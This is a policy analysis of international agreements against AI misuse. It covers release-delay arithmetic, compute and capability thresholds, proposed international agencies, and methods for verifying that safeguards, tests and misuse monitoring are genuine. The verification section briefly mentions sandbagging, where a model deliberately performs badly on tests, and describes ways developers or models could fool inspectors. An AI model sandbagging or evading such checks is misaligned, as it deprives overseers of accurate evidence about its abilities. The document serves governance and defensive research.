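The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, used the term in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argued that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread, that preventing this indefinitely would require very intrusive controls, and that governments should instead use the early months to prepare. AISI similarly describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models.

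Suppose that a closed model shows a new hacking ability in January, and an open model has the same ability six months later. Defenders need nine months to repair the most important software. The period of exposure is:

9 months for defence − 6 months of lag = 3 months

Delaying the release of the open weights shortens that period directly, but only if other developers wait too. The table shows how changes to the example affect the length of the period.

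| Change | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 − 6 | 3 months |
| All developers delay for two weeks | 9 − 6 − 0.5 | 2.5 months |
| All developers delay for three months | 9 − 6 − 3 | None |
| Only the leading open developer delays for three months, and a rival one month behind doesn't wait | 9 − 6 − 1 | 2 months |
| Defenders get the closed model two months late | 9 + 2 − 6 | 5 months |
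| Defenders finish two months sooner | 7 − 6 | 1 month |

The fourth row supports a treaty, because a company that waits three months on its own loses customers and gives the world only a month of safety, whereas a rule that makes every company wait removes the exposure entirely. The fifth row shows the harm in making defenders wait for access, as ENISA had to. Faster repairs help whether or not anyone else cooperates.

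The calculation is optimistic in some ways. It assumes that attackers can't misuse or steal the closed model in the meantime, and that all defenders finish their repairs on the same day. In practice, a bank might install a repair within a week, while a rural clinic might never install it. New capabilities also keep arriving. If a similar one appeared every six months and each left defenders exposed for three months, they would be exposed half the time.

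Delaying release is far less useful when defences take years to build. If it takes three years to make DNA screening compulsory worldwide and build better disease surveillance, a three-month delay with the same six-month lag cuts the exposure only from 30 months to 27. For biological capabilities, a treaty would therefore need a threshold that holds back the weights until the defences are ready.

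## Shared thresholds and international agencies

An agreement that restricts the release of dangerous model weights, or requires developers to check their users, has to state which models it covers and who applies the rule. Governments could measure the computation used to train a model, which is easy but a poor guide to danger. They could instead test what the model can do, which is more relevant but slow and easy to dispute. The bodies analysts have proposed for checking models range from a loose network of national institutes, the only one that existed by December 2026, to an agency working alongside an international laboratory.

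### Counting computation

A compute threshold applies extra duties to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. For a language model, a common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A model with 300 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text would take about:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

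The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded, required reports only above 10²⁶. A model between the two thresholds would fall under the Act's presumption but would not have triggered the order's reporting requirement.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, so a regulator can learn about the model before anyone can steal or misuse it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that training runs below the threshold would face a lighter regulatory burden. The threshold is hard to choose, however. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The lowest, from Andrea Miotti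 and Akash Wasil, would cover GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent story.

Any fixed compute threshold also goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Suppose that the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 10²⁶ ÷ 2³, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵, in 2029. A threshold of 10²⁶ would cover the 2026 model but not the 2029 one, although both would help an attacker equally.

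Belfield nevertheless expects thresholds to rise, so that they keep covering only the few largest models. That suits a government that wants to watch the frontier. But an agreement on misuse needs a falling threshold, because a model that can help someone build a weapon stays dangerous after better models appear. A falling threshold would cover more developers every year, including some small ones. Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while two other researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggest revising it every couple of months.

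A count of training operations can miss a dangerous model. GLM-5.3 became far better at exploiting software flaws through further training on the same base model, and analysts disagree about whether to count such later training. The count can also miss specialised biological models such as Evo 2, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, well below the European threshold. Participants in a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) saw two separate dangers: general chatbots spread knowledge to more people, while specialised tools may let experts do worse things than before. A single threshold is unlikely to suit both, and Biden's order had a separate one of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

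### Measuring capability

A capability threshold applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as significantly helping a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. Such a threshold suits an agreement on misuse because it describes the harm governments want to prevent.

It also takes much more time and effort. The laboratory trial described earlier took eight weeks and was still too small to settle the question. Testing can begin only after the model exists, so a thief could steal the weights before the testers finish.

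Cheaper tests are harder to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, though passing doesn't necessarily mean it is dangerous. Righetti suggests deciding what evidence would persuade a sceptical official, then designing the test to produce it. The UK AI Security Institute has cautioned that its evaluations can't certify a model as safe.

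One response is to require developers to show that their models are safe. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from IDAIS, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, calls for independent audits and a "high-confidence safety case" before a developer deploys any model above specified capability thresholds. This would move the expense to the developer, but auditors would still need to know what makes a safety case convincing.

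Capability thresholds go out of date more slowly than compute thresholds because the danger they describe stays the same. But the tests for that danger become less reliable as developers tune models to them. Better defences can also make a threshold too strict. For example, the same advice from a chatbot would be less useful to an attacker if every supplier of synthetic DNA screened its orders.

One compromise is to use computation to select models for testing, then use their capability to decide how to treat them. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, compares this to bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators considered both a bank's size and how much damage its failure would do. He proposes a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, together with capability "well beyond the prior state of the art".

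Limiting an agreement on misuse to models beyond the state of the art is a mistake. A cheap open model that matches last year's best closed model would fall outside that limit, yet attackers may choose it. The test should be whether a model is dangerous, regardless of what other models can do.

### The same risks under different rules

Governments and developers already name many of the same risks. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, asks developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 covers nearly the same four. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological, chemical and cyber risks, although the company dropped persuasion from its main list in 2025.

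China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) warns that terrorists could use AI to get knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also covers cyberattacks and loss of control. According to GCSP, it has a separate tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ operations, which is about the level South Korea uses as a reference point.

These documents differ much more on when a risk becomes unacceptable. The European code lets each developer define its own risk levels. OpenAI describes particular abilities, while DeepSeek compares a new model with those of its competitors. A model could therefore reach the top tier under one company's policy and not under another's, even if both companies trusted the same test results. Negotiators could probably copy the list of biological and cyber risks from the documents, but they would have to write the thresholds themselves.

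### Whether a threshold can last

James Lewis, writing for CEPA, thinks nobody can yet write a durable shared threshold for AI. He draws a contrast with the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries that bases its thresholds on a missile's range and payload. An engineer can calculate those physical quantities, whereas "significant help" with a weapon depends on who needs the help and what else they have.

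The Missile Technology Control Regime survived because its members could change its rules. When it began in 1987, the rules covered missiles able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. In 1993 the members extended them to missiles with lighter payloads, because a chemical or biological warhead can weigh much less than a nuclear one.

A treaty on AI could likewise state the harm in its main text and put the tests and numbers in an annex that experts revise, but such revisions can be slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a shortened procedure for updating its lists of chemicals, yet Novichok nerve agents joined the lists only in June 2020, 27 months after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. Open models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, so a change that took 27 months would come several model generations late.

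Lewis is therefore right about the numbers, but they don't justify having no agreement. His alternative, amending existing treaties, would be no faster. An amendment to the Biological Weapons Convention takes effect only after a majority of members accept it, and even then it binds only the members that have accepted it.

Revising the rules faster means giving a technical body the power to change them without a new vote by every government. Stauffacher proposes that the UN's new scientific panel on AI revise them on a fixed schedule. The UN General Assembly appointed that panel in February 2026 over American objections, so the US government is unlikely to let it decide which American models need extra controls.

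### Five designs

The main proposals differ in what they examine and in how much power they give to an international body.

| Design | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certification of countries** | A country's AI laws and evidence that they work | An international organisation | A certificate that opens trade |
| **Agency tied to chips** | Risk assessments, data-centre records and, later, inspections | The agency judges compliance, and chip-exporting states act on it | Access to advanced chips |
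| **Compact on four risks** | Test results and incident reports | Each government | Shared definitions and warnings |
| **Framework convention** | Scientific assessments of risk | A political council | A tier of restrictions for each kind of system |
| **Network of institutes** | Access to models | No common authority | Test results and common methods |

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave national regulators to oversee companies. Certified countries would refuse to import any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop selling advanced chips to uncertified countries.

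Aviation already works partly like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international standards, and can bar a country's airlines from the US if its government doesn't meet them. China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the same standards.

To see how the scheme would work for AI, suppose a company in an imaginary country, Norland, plans to train a model, Heron, with the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations calculated earlier. This is above Trager and colleagues' example threshold of 10²⁴, so the company applies to Norland's regulator for a licence, describing the training data, methods and hardware. The data centre needs its own licence because it has more than 1,000 advanced chips, and its operator may not rent them to an unlicensed project.

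After Heron is trained, outside testers find that it refuses dangerous requests but helps substantially with hacking once they remove the refusals. The regulator allows the company to sell access with account checks, but forbids it to publish the weights.

The international organisation's auditors visit Norland's regulator and check whether the country's law meets the common standard and whether officials have the skill and authority to apply it. They never examine Heron itself. Norland passes, so a company in Sudmark, another certified country, can now build Heron into software for booking hospital appointments and sell the product in other certified countries. Norland can also keep importing chips.

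Two years later, the auditors discover that Norland has been approving models without testing them, and the organisation withdraws Norland's certificate. Sudmark must keep out Norland's AI, and Sudmark's software company has to replace Heron or lose its export customers. This gives Norland's government a strong reason to fix its regulator. But much of the cost falls on firms that did nothing wrong, which might make the organisation hesitate to withdraw a large country's certificate.

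Trager and colleagues try to keep members from ignoring violations by making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Every member would have to write the restrictions into its own law, so a violator would be punished automatically unless governments acted to prevent it. The drawback is that if one large market left, others might follow.

The design protects commercial secrets fairly well, since Norland's own officials handle the details of Heron. It also lets poorer countries take part, because the organisation could monitor companies for governments that lack the staff. Many would need that help, judging by the gaps the World Internet Conference found in national incident reporting.

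Certification does much less against someone who downloads an open model. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. A downloaded model does not pass through customs, and a criminal can use it without a certificate. The scheme would work mainly by pressing governments to stop dangerous models from getting out. It covers only civilian AI, so it would not restrict military and intelligence agencies.

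### An agency tied to chips

Belfield's International AI Agency would look at companies and data centres as well as national rules. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would set and monitor safeguards and help countries benefit from the technology. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would let a country import large numbers of the most advanced chips only if it met the agency's standards.

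Belfield would build this in stages. National institutes would test models and agree on methods, and governments would turn those methods into common safeguards. The agency would then check compliance, at first from published documents and only later by visiting data centres. Very few buyers would notice the chip rules, which would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips, according to an estimate by Belfield and several co-authors.

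Chips are a good incentive because companies need new ones every few years and can't easily stockpile them. Only a few allied countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so a small group could start the scheme. Belfield expects that group to exclude China, at least initially, because of hostility between the US and China, fear of Chinese spying, and China's objections to existing chip controls.

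This is a severe weakness for an agreement on misuse. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, and an agency without China would have no authority over their release. Belfield argues that the scheme would at least let China get advanced chips by accepting verified safeguards. That was a clear improvement on a near-total ban when he wrote in 2024, but it's a weaker offer now that the US government has cleared some Chinese companies to buy the H200 without asking for any safeguards in return.

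Belfield also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous data centres. If better algorithms let developers build them with far fewer chips, controlling chips would be much less effective.

### Four "ultimate risks"

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks with no central regulator. The compact would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and irreversible loss of control. According to the ICT4Peace Foundation, the group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, suggested at the July 2026 launch that countries could agree on a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, tests before deployment, and a register of dangerous incidents. GCSP, which co-hosted the launch, suggests reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours.

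GCSP's list of incidents is one of the most useful parts of the package. It includes theft of model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and failures of biological safeguards. The United States and China have not yet published a definition of an incident for their own channel, and could borrow much of GCSP's list.

The compact would also give countries without frontier developers a role. Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) argues that importing countries can set safety conditions through public purchasing, insurance and certification. Brazil, for instance, could refuse to buy an untested model for its hospitals. That would influence companies that want Brazilian customers, but not a developer that releases its model's weights for free.

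Manipulation looks like the hardest of the four to define narrowly. Governments disagree about where political persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and some could use a treaty to justify censorship. The ICT4Peace Foundation's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) names only two "ultimate dangers": irreversible loss of control and AI that enables weapons of mass destruction. That shorter list would be easier to defend, although ordinary cyberattacks would need a separate rule.

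Stauffacher thinks no binding agreement on extreme risks will win broad support unless it also offers access to AI. He notes that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belong to none of the major international initiatives on governing AI. They would have little reason to help protect a technology they can't use. He wants richer countries to pay for shared computing centres and open models, and to do it early, because many poorer countries feel the nuclear powers never fully delivered the civilian technology they promised.

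### A convention with protocols

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty structure borrowed from environmental law. Governments would first sign a general convention on benefits, risks and decision-making, then add protocols with specific duties. The first protocol would be on public safety and cover both weapons and loss of control.

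Under that protocol, a scientific commission would assess the danger from each kind of system and a political council would decide how much danger to accept. An agency would set standards and check them, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. Systems would fall into four tiers:

1. **Negligible risk:** no common rules.
2. **Manageable risk:** national licences that follow common standards.
3. **Tolerable risk:** development only in an international laboratory.
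4. **Unacceptable risk:** no development until better safety measures exist.

Separating the two decisions is sensible, because scientists have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from decades of data on pumps and valves, but nobody can calculate the yearly chance that a model will help to cause an epidemic. Under the proposal, officials would use the most cautious credible estimate when scientists disagree, which could put many useful models in the third tier.

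The convention could begin with a protocol on misuse and add one on loss of control later, with both aims stated from the start. This would avoid some of the confusion over purpose that Finke warns about. How quickly this approach would produce protocols is hard to predict. Governments followed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol two years later, but the climate convention opened for signature in 1992, and the first protocol with binding emissions targets took effect in 2005.

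### A network of testers

National testing institutes already exist, though they have no power to jointly approve models. An international network of them first met in November 2024. Its members included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, but not China. An institute gets access to a model, tests it and shares its methods or results with the others.

Belfield sees this as the foundation for his agency. If the institutes agreed on the best way to test for biological risk and each government adopted it, that method would become an international standard without a treaty. Companies would also avoid repeating similar tests for a dozen governments.

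The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows that such cooperation is possible when a model's weights are public. To test a closed model, an institute generally needs the developer's permission or a domestic law that gives it access, and a Chinese company might not want American officials to test its best system.

IDAIS would go a step further and have national authorities meet, agree on incident reporting and commit to emergency plans. This would be a modest addition to the network, and China would be the most valuable new member.

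### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Belfield's proposal for an agency relies on comparing training a model to enriching uranium. The comparison is good in some ways, since both need large, expensive sites and scarce equipment, and the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment, but only one to three companies at many steps in making advanced chips. He also points out that the IAEA started small. It opened in 1957 and did not agree on its model for full inspections until the early 1970s.

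Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, reply that nuclear inspectors look for materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is software that people can copy. The IAEA's threshold for a possible bomb, 8 kilograms of plutonium, is based on physics and has lasted for decades, but AI has no similar threshold. And unlike a country that gives away its uranium, a developer that publishes its model's weights still has them, and it can't take back the copies.

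Part of their case is now out of date. In 2023 they saw no hard evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and thought fear of one was distracting governments from harms already happening. The tests and break-ins of 2026 have since given governments much better evidence about cyberattacks, though not about human extinction.

The comparison is therefore strongest for training new models and weakest for using finished ones. It is more helpful to people who worry about loss of control, because they want to know about dangerous training runs before they finish. It is less helpful against misuse, because most attackers use a frontier model that somebody else has built.

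The politics are more encouraging. The nuclear powers supported the IAEA because none of them wanted more countries to get nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues think the leading powers' interests diverge more on AI, but that these powers all want to keep smaller actors from threatening them, for example with open models. An agency limited to misuse by non-state actors would draw on that shared interest.

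Afina and Lewis prefer other models, such as the staged approval of new medicines and the UN's climate panel, which assesses evidence without conducting inspections. Staged approval is better suited to preventing misuse, because the check comes just before release, when a government can still prevent the harm.

### The Paris Call, the United Nations and China

Current efforts are near the weak end of this range. France launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November 2026, and six countries and ten companies signed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers.

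These priorities are sensible and would strengthen the network of institutes. But the signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadline or common risk threshold. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, didn't sign, and neither did Google or Meta. *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that Britain wants to take international standards to the G20 in 2027. That would at least bring them before the United States and China.

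On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had already suggested a single roadmap with annexes that governments could negotiate separately, along with a common way to evaluate frontier models. This is close to the framework convention. A short text of principles might be possible in a year. Independent oversight of American companies is much less likely, since Trump rejected global AI regulation the same month.

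China's proposal gives more weight to access. Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Chinese officials offered Shanghai as its headquarters. They emphasised cooperation on development, help for poorer countries, and work on common rules and standards. The original proposal included no threshold for dangerous models and no inspectors.

In Belfield's terms, this is mostly the second of the IAEA's two jobs. It could still be useful, because countries that want computing power and training would have a reason to join. If Beijing made that help conditional on testing models and reporting incidents, the arrangement would be closer to the bargain Stauffacher wants. Without such conditions, the organisation would spread the benefits of AI but do little to keep dangerous models from attackers.

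## Verifying that safeguards are in place

A government that joins an agreement on misuse will want evidence that the other members are keeping it. Inspectors could check a limit on training partly by counting chips and the computation they do, but a misuse agreement needs evidence that safeguards work on every copy of a model in service, against a few attackers among a huge number of ordinary users. By late 2026, governments could have started verifying safeguards with inspectors, outside tests and whistleblower programmes, but technology to prove to a rival government which model a company was running was still years away.

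### Why counting chips is not enough

Training a frontier model takes several months and thousands of advanced chips, which are expensive, made by few companies, and housed in large buildings that draw a lot of power. Training also moves much more data between chips than answering users' questions does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore suggests that inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips so that the chips can still answer questions but can't efficiently train a large model together.

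An attacker might misuse a frontier model with only a few chips for an hour, on the same machines that serve everyone else. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for work that takes thousands of chips several months, and they accept that most of the methods would be unreliable for smaller uses of a frontier model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that proposed AI agreements depend largely on controlling hardware, and that earlier research did not establish how little computation a violation can use before the checks fail. Misuse needs too little computation for these checks to work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also treats the creation of a new AI as much easier to check than dangerous use of an existing one.

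To monitor how others use a model, Scher and Thiergart explain, a government must know about every running copy and must also know that each copy has the agreed oversight. Nobody can do this once a developer publishes the weights, as Pan and Cheng argue, so the checks can work only for models that stay on known servers. For such a model, the other governments need evidence for four claims:

1. The developer has tested the model for dangerous abilities.
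2. The safeguards resist people who try to get round them.
3. The model in service is the one that the developer tested.
4. The developer detects misuse and reports it.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six "layers". Each layer, if fully developed, could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI by itself, so a state that fooled one would still have to fool the others. Baker and colleagues think only chip features and network taps might reveal small uses of a model. The other entries in the table are judgements about a misuse agreement.

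| Layer | How it works | Value for checking safeguards | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | The chip signs a record of the model, code and data it used | Potentially high, even for small uses | Little, unless someone breaks the chip's security |
| **Network taps** | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Potentially high, if they cover every connection | User data and model details |
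| **Analogue sensors** | Meters record power use, heat and similar signals | Low, because a small use disappears in the margin of error | How busy a data centre is |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations confidentially | Good if many people know of the violation | Company secrets that staff mention |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff on agreed subjects | Similar, but some staff may lie | Company secrets that staff mention |
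| **National intelligence** | Governments spy on one another | Uncertain, but needs no consent | Whatever the spies find |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. For the layers that use chips, taps and sensors, Baker and colleagues give no dates, but they expect states to be able to get round them until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart do estimate how long governments would need to design and introduce particular methods:

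| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Less than 1 year |
| Misuse filters that let inspectors check a service with limited access | 1 to 2 years |
| Proof that the tested and deployed models are the same | 1 to 4 years |
| Security that keeps weights inside known data centres | 1 to 5 years |
| Chips with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | 2 to 5 years |
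| Restrictions on nearly all the world's AI chips | 2 to 6 years |

Except for the methods in the top row, each of these needs some new technology. Scher and Thiergart think fewer than 200 experts could probably develop each one in a year, although installing it might take thousands of people. They have low confidence in most of the figures and call their assumptions "very optimistic". They assume, for example, that governments care about the problem as much as the United States cared about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

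Governments have made no such effort, and progress seems to have been slow. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling deployed models. In September 2026, Ansari estimated that hardware that can prove which model it is running was roughly two to three years away, and that mathematical proofs that could do the same without trusted hardware were five to ten years away.

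### Testing the model

The simplest evidence that a developer has tested a model is the developer's own report. The four large services that Ansari examined (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) all publish test results, but none provides cryptographic proof that the results are genuine, so a rival government would learn only what the company says it did.

Inspectors could watch the tests or run their own. Neither needs new technology, but inspectors would need enough access to be sure they were seeing the real model, and the same access could help them steal it.

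Confidential computing could reduce that conflict. It uses a sealed area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to keep its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. A test would go like this:

1. Both sides read and approve the program that will run the test.
2. The developer supplies the encrypted model and the tester supplies encrypted questions.
3. The sealed area decrypts both and runs the approved program.
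4. The chip releases only an agreed result, such as pass or fail, with a digital signature.

The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. A thousand pass-or-fail results would reveal very little of the model, because they contain at most 1,000 bits of information, whereas a model with 300 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 4.8 trillion bits.

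However, the method is only as secure as the chip. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. A government that controls the building can also attack the chips physically, and Nvidia did not design its version of the method to withstand such attacks.

A secure test can still give the wrong result. A developer might deliberately make its model perform badly, or the model might do so itself, which researchers call sandbagging. Scher and Thiergart think that for sufficiently advanced AI it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out a model's full ability. Attackers also have more time than testers to look for a dangerous ability.

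### Testing the safeguards

A model with dangerous abilities may still be acceptable if its safeguards work. Red teams can try to defeat them, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) warns that such tests cover only known kinds of threat.

A simple calculation shows how little even a perfect result proves. Suppose that testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help and all of them fail. If one attempt in 1,000 really succeeded, the chance of this result would be:

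0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the success rate is below one in 1,000. But if it were one in 10,000, attackers who made 100,000 attempts would still succeed about ten times. They might also find a method that nobody had tested.

Ansari's ratings suggest that an agreement could protect better against ordinary criminals than against experts. He judged 13 of the 20 measures adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources, and three against the most capable users. These are one researcher's judgements, but they are consistent with the measures' design, since companies mainly intended them to prevent casual and moderately skilled misuse.

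A government can test the safeguards on another country's AI models through ordinary accounts, without that country's permission. But Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers from their questions or internet addresses and give them safer answers. Testers who do get dangerous help also can't tell whether the developer removed its safeguards or never had good ones. The difference matters to an agreement because removing safeguards is cheating, whereas never having had good ones may be due to incompetence.

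If testers find a way to bypass the safeguards, attackers and spies could use it too. An agreement should therefore require testers to report it to the developer quickly and keep it secret until the developer has fixed the flaw.

### Matching the tested model to the one in service

A company could pass every test with a model that has safeguards and then sell access to a different one. The usual way to detect this is with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash. Without seeing the weights, inspectors could record the tested model's hash and compare it with the hash that a secure chip signs while running the model customers use.

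*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working system of this kind. Before the system loads a model, it compares hashes of the weights and settings with the expected values. An agreement would need to extend this check to the filters, because the same weights are much more dangerous without them.

Developers often make legitimate changes to a model between outside testing and release, which complicates comparing the two versions by hash. Any change to a filter alters the hash, whether it improves the filter or weakens it. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record of each change, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. The parties would still have to agree on how much change requires a new test, and even a small change to the weights can remove a model's refusals.

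Researchers disagree about how close confidential computing on AI chips is to being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that it did not yet support work spread across several chips, which large models require. *Trusting What You Cannot See* described it as impractical for large models because of limited memory and slower performance. Ansari thinks it is ready for production and companies just haven't built it into their AI services. He may be right about commercial use, but a treaty also requires chips that a hostile government can't secretly alter.

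The developer can also store a random sample of requests and answers, and a computer that both sides trust can rerun the requests on the declared model to check whether the answers match. Rounding errors and deliberate randomness can make the same model give different answers, but Baker and colleagues list fixes for both. They estimate that storing the data would add about 0.01 percent to the cost of producing the answers.

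Whether repetition works depends on how often the company cheats. If it leaves the filter off for a share v of requests and inspectors repeat n of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

Inspectors who repeated a request 1,000 times would almost certainly catch a company that left the filter off for 1 percent of its traffic. They would have a 0.1 percent chance of catching a company that left it off for only one request in a million, as a favour to a few customers.

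Stored requests may contain medical details, trade secrets or classified information. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them for only a few days, letting large customers store their own, or having inspectors use hashes to choose a small sample without seeing the content. But a customer that stored its own requests could delete the incriminating ones, so this option suits hospitals better than unknown buyers.

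All of these methods check copies that a developer has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment outside the chips that records a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a computer cluster. This could reveal undeclared work in a known cluster, but not a copy in a building that inspectors don't know about. The proposal also doesn't cover checking whether the declared work follows the rules.

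### Chips that can enforce rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are the most ambitious of these methods. Each AI chip would have a separate security processor inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could report what the chip is doing, or block it from running a restricted model without the required filter. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Adding it would be much cheaper than replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

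The United States and China would each worry that the other had built a secret weakness into the device's design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each side make its own security processor to the same specification. Every output would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their results differed. The paper also suggests placing one side's protective enclosure inside the other's.

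Inspectors would test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

If 5,000 devices are compromised, inspectors have a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one. Sampling is therefore a good check on a secret training project, which needs thousands of chips. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. Inspectors would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding that device, and the stolen model could then run on ordinary chips. The same inspections are thus much better at enforcing a training limit than at preventing misuse.

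Enforcement built into chips also gives power to whoever sets the rules. A government might fear that a rival could use this power to switch off its data centres during a crisis. Governments would find it easier to accept chips that only report violations.

Ansari judged 17 of the 20 measures inadequate against a powerful state that runs an AI service itself, and the other three only partly effective. This matters less for an agreement that covers only misuse by non-state actors, because governments would have little reason to cheat. Modest checks might be enough to expose careless companies and weak regulators. If an agreement restricted governments' own hacking, the checks would have to work even when governments did all they could to cheat.

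### Detecting and reporting misuse

Developers already keep records that inspectors could use. Ansari reports that OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and Google keeps its logs for 60 or 90 days depending on the model. Inspectors who arrived four months after an attack might therefore find no logs of it. Some approved OpenAI customers can also have their data excluded from the logs.

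A lack of reports is hard to interpret, because a company with no misuse and a company with no monitoring would both report none. Inspectors could check by planting decoys, which are harmless requests that look like the start of an attack. *Trusting What You Cannot See* mentions a similar method from volunteer computing, in which organisers included tasks with known answers to reduce errors. If a developer really detects 80 percent of such requests, the chance that it will detect all of 20 decoys is:

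0.8²⁰ ≈ 1 percent

A small number of decoys can expose a false claim of near-perfect monitoring. They would show little about whether the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar kind of attack, and a developer that recognised the decoys could make its monitoring look better than it was.

A company might also detect misuse and hide it. Insiders who could expose this are the best protection. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, so a company-wide decision to stop reporting would be hard to keep secret. But only a few people might know about a decision to ignore misuse by one important customer, and their number may fall as AI takes over more of the monitoring.

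Customers worry that a company will use misuse checks as an excuse to collect everything they write. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* describes a system in which an investigation produces a report that both the user and the company can read. A test confirmed that both received the same contents and reasons. Sharing the report would discourage secret surveillance, but it would also alert a terrorist to the investigation. An agreement could let the company delay the user's copy while police investigate.

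### Rare attackers and false alarms

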